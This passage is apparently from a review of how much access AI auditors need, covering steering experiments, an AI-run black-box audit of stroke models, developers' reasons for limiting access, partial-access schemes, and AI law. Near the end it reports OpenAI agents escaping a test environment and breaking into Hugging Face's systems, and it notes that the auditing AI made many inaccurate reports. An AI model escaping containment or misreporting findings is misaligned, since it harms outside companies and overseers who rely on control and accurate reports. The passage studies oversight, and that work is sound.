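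Their results on court cases are harder to interpret. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one written sentence. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, Llama convicted black defendants 14.4 percentage points less often than white ones. When only the dialect of the sentence differed, the gap was 1.4 points in the same direction. Steering gave a gap of about 3 points in the opposite direction.

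Cyberey and colleagues point out that steering is more consistent, because directions found from two different datasets never disagreed about which group the model favoured. This agreement is evidence for steering, but both directions could share the same mistake. The size of the effect also varied, and a model trained on legal text scored 19.7 with one direction and 4.6 with the other.

Someone studying belief could instead steer along a direction for truth and check whether the model's bets about the rivers change. This test would depend on the method's main assumption, that a single direction captures the concept.

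### An audit by queries alone

The best result for black-box access comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some contained a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay in treatment.

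Astra could send any patient's details to a model and receive its prediction. It audited each model three times without knowing which ones were flawed, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also wrote formulas that reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions. When Liu and Yang repeated the audit for two of the models with the weights available, the figure for those models rose only from 94.7% with queries alone to 95.1%.

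Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, and 15% of all the reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. The excess is less of a problem because the planted flaw was nearly always at the top of the list. An ordinary program Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so the task didn't need a frontier model.

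This shows that queries can be enough, but under conditions that make a black-box audit unusually easy. Each stroke model takes 25 numbers, most of them 0 or 1, so an auditor can vary them one at a time and cover most of what the model does. The model returns an exact score, and it can't recognise an audit or decide to misreport. The flaws were also large. One kind lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to look for. A language model differs in nearly all these respects, so Casper and colleagues' first objection, about the number of inputs, still applies to Astra itself, though it hardly applies to the stroke models.

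The stroke audit fits Goyal, Cen and Ho's finding that access to a model's internals adds little when the outputs define what the auditor wants to know.

Cen and Alur (2024) propose that every auditor should have at least black-box access, with any further access depending on the audit's purpose. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access isn't enough, because Cen and Alur treat it only as a minimum. The proposal also matters in practice, since some investigators don't get even black-box access.

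### Why developers limit access

Developers worry about trade secrets and about exposing personal or sensitive data. Goyal and colleagues note that even an ordinary API allows model stealing and distillation, and lets outsiders extract some of a model's training data and find ways around its safeguards. Deeper access could make all of this easier. If the weights leaked, the developer would lose much of what it spent on the model, and anyone who had them could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

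Casper and colleagues take the risk of leaks seriously but think developers also have less respectable motives for limiting access. A thorough audit might reveal that a system performs badly or that its developer was careless, which could damage the company's reputation or make it liable. They cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs.

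Casper and colleagues also argue that other industries have dealt with the risk of leaks. Financial auditors see confidential records under contracts that forbid disclosure, and American law requires them to be independent of the companies they audit. AI companies already trust their own staff with secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them. Casper and colleagues think an auditor may be less likely to pass on those secrets than an employee who changes jobs.

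### Partial access

Several arrangements would let an auditor examine a model's internals without taking a copy of the model. One is a research API that runs white-box methods on the developer's servers and returns the results. To train a truth probe on a model the size of Llama-3.3 70B, an auditor might need one hidden state for each of 500 statements. At two bytes per number, those hidden states take up about 8 megabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the weights.

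The developer would still have to be careful about which numbers it returned. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal values may let an outsider reconstruct parameters. For example, someone with both the final activations and all the logits for enough prompts could calculate the final matrix that Carlini and colleagues recovered only up to an unknown factor. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

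In a stricter version, the auditor develops her tests on a mock model, then submits them to the developer, who runs them on the real model. She could submit a probe this way and receive only its score for each statement, not the activations. But she would have to trust that the developer ran her code on the right model, so hardware that can prove which model it is running would help.

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, on computers that the developer controls. This costs more, but it lets them follow up an unexpected result without negotiating a new interface. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

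Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, are a more permanent form of this. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A study of a model's beliefs could use both. An embedded evaluator could check whether a probe of the activations agrees with the model's answers, and outside auditors could repeat the part that needs only text.

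The labels "black", "grey" and "white" are too coarse to describe these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues (2026), whom Goyal and colleagues cite, classify access by the type of model access, what evaluators learn about training data and safety measures, and how long they have. Time can matter as much as the other two, because an evaluator with full white-box access for two days may not be able to collect the labelled statements and controls that a trustworthy probe needs.

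### What the law requires, and an investigation in 2026

Laws often call for evaluations without specifying how much access evaluators should have. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, requires the large ones to disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks, but that requirement doesn't entitle the evaluators to any particular access.

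The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of any model that poses a systemic risk, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chain of thought. They may provide this access through an API. Seeing the chain of thought would be a real help to anyone looking for misreports, since closed APIs now hide most of it.

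A serious incident doesn't guarantee access either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this. It requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

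Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They and the company agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Working on site may have let the researchers see records that no API user could, but they had less than black-box access to the main model involved because they couldn't query it. They couldn't ask it the same question twice, offer it a bet or compare its answers with and without pressure, so any conclusion about what it believed during the attack had to come from existing evidence.
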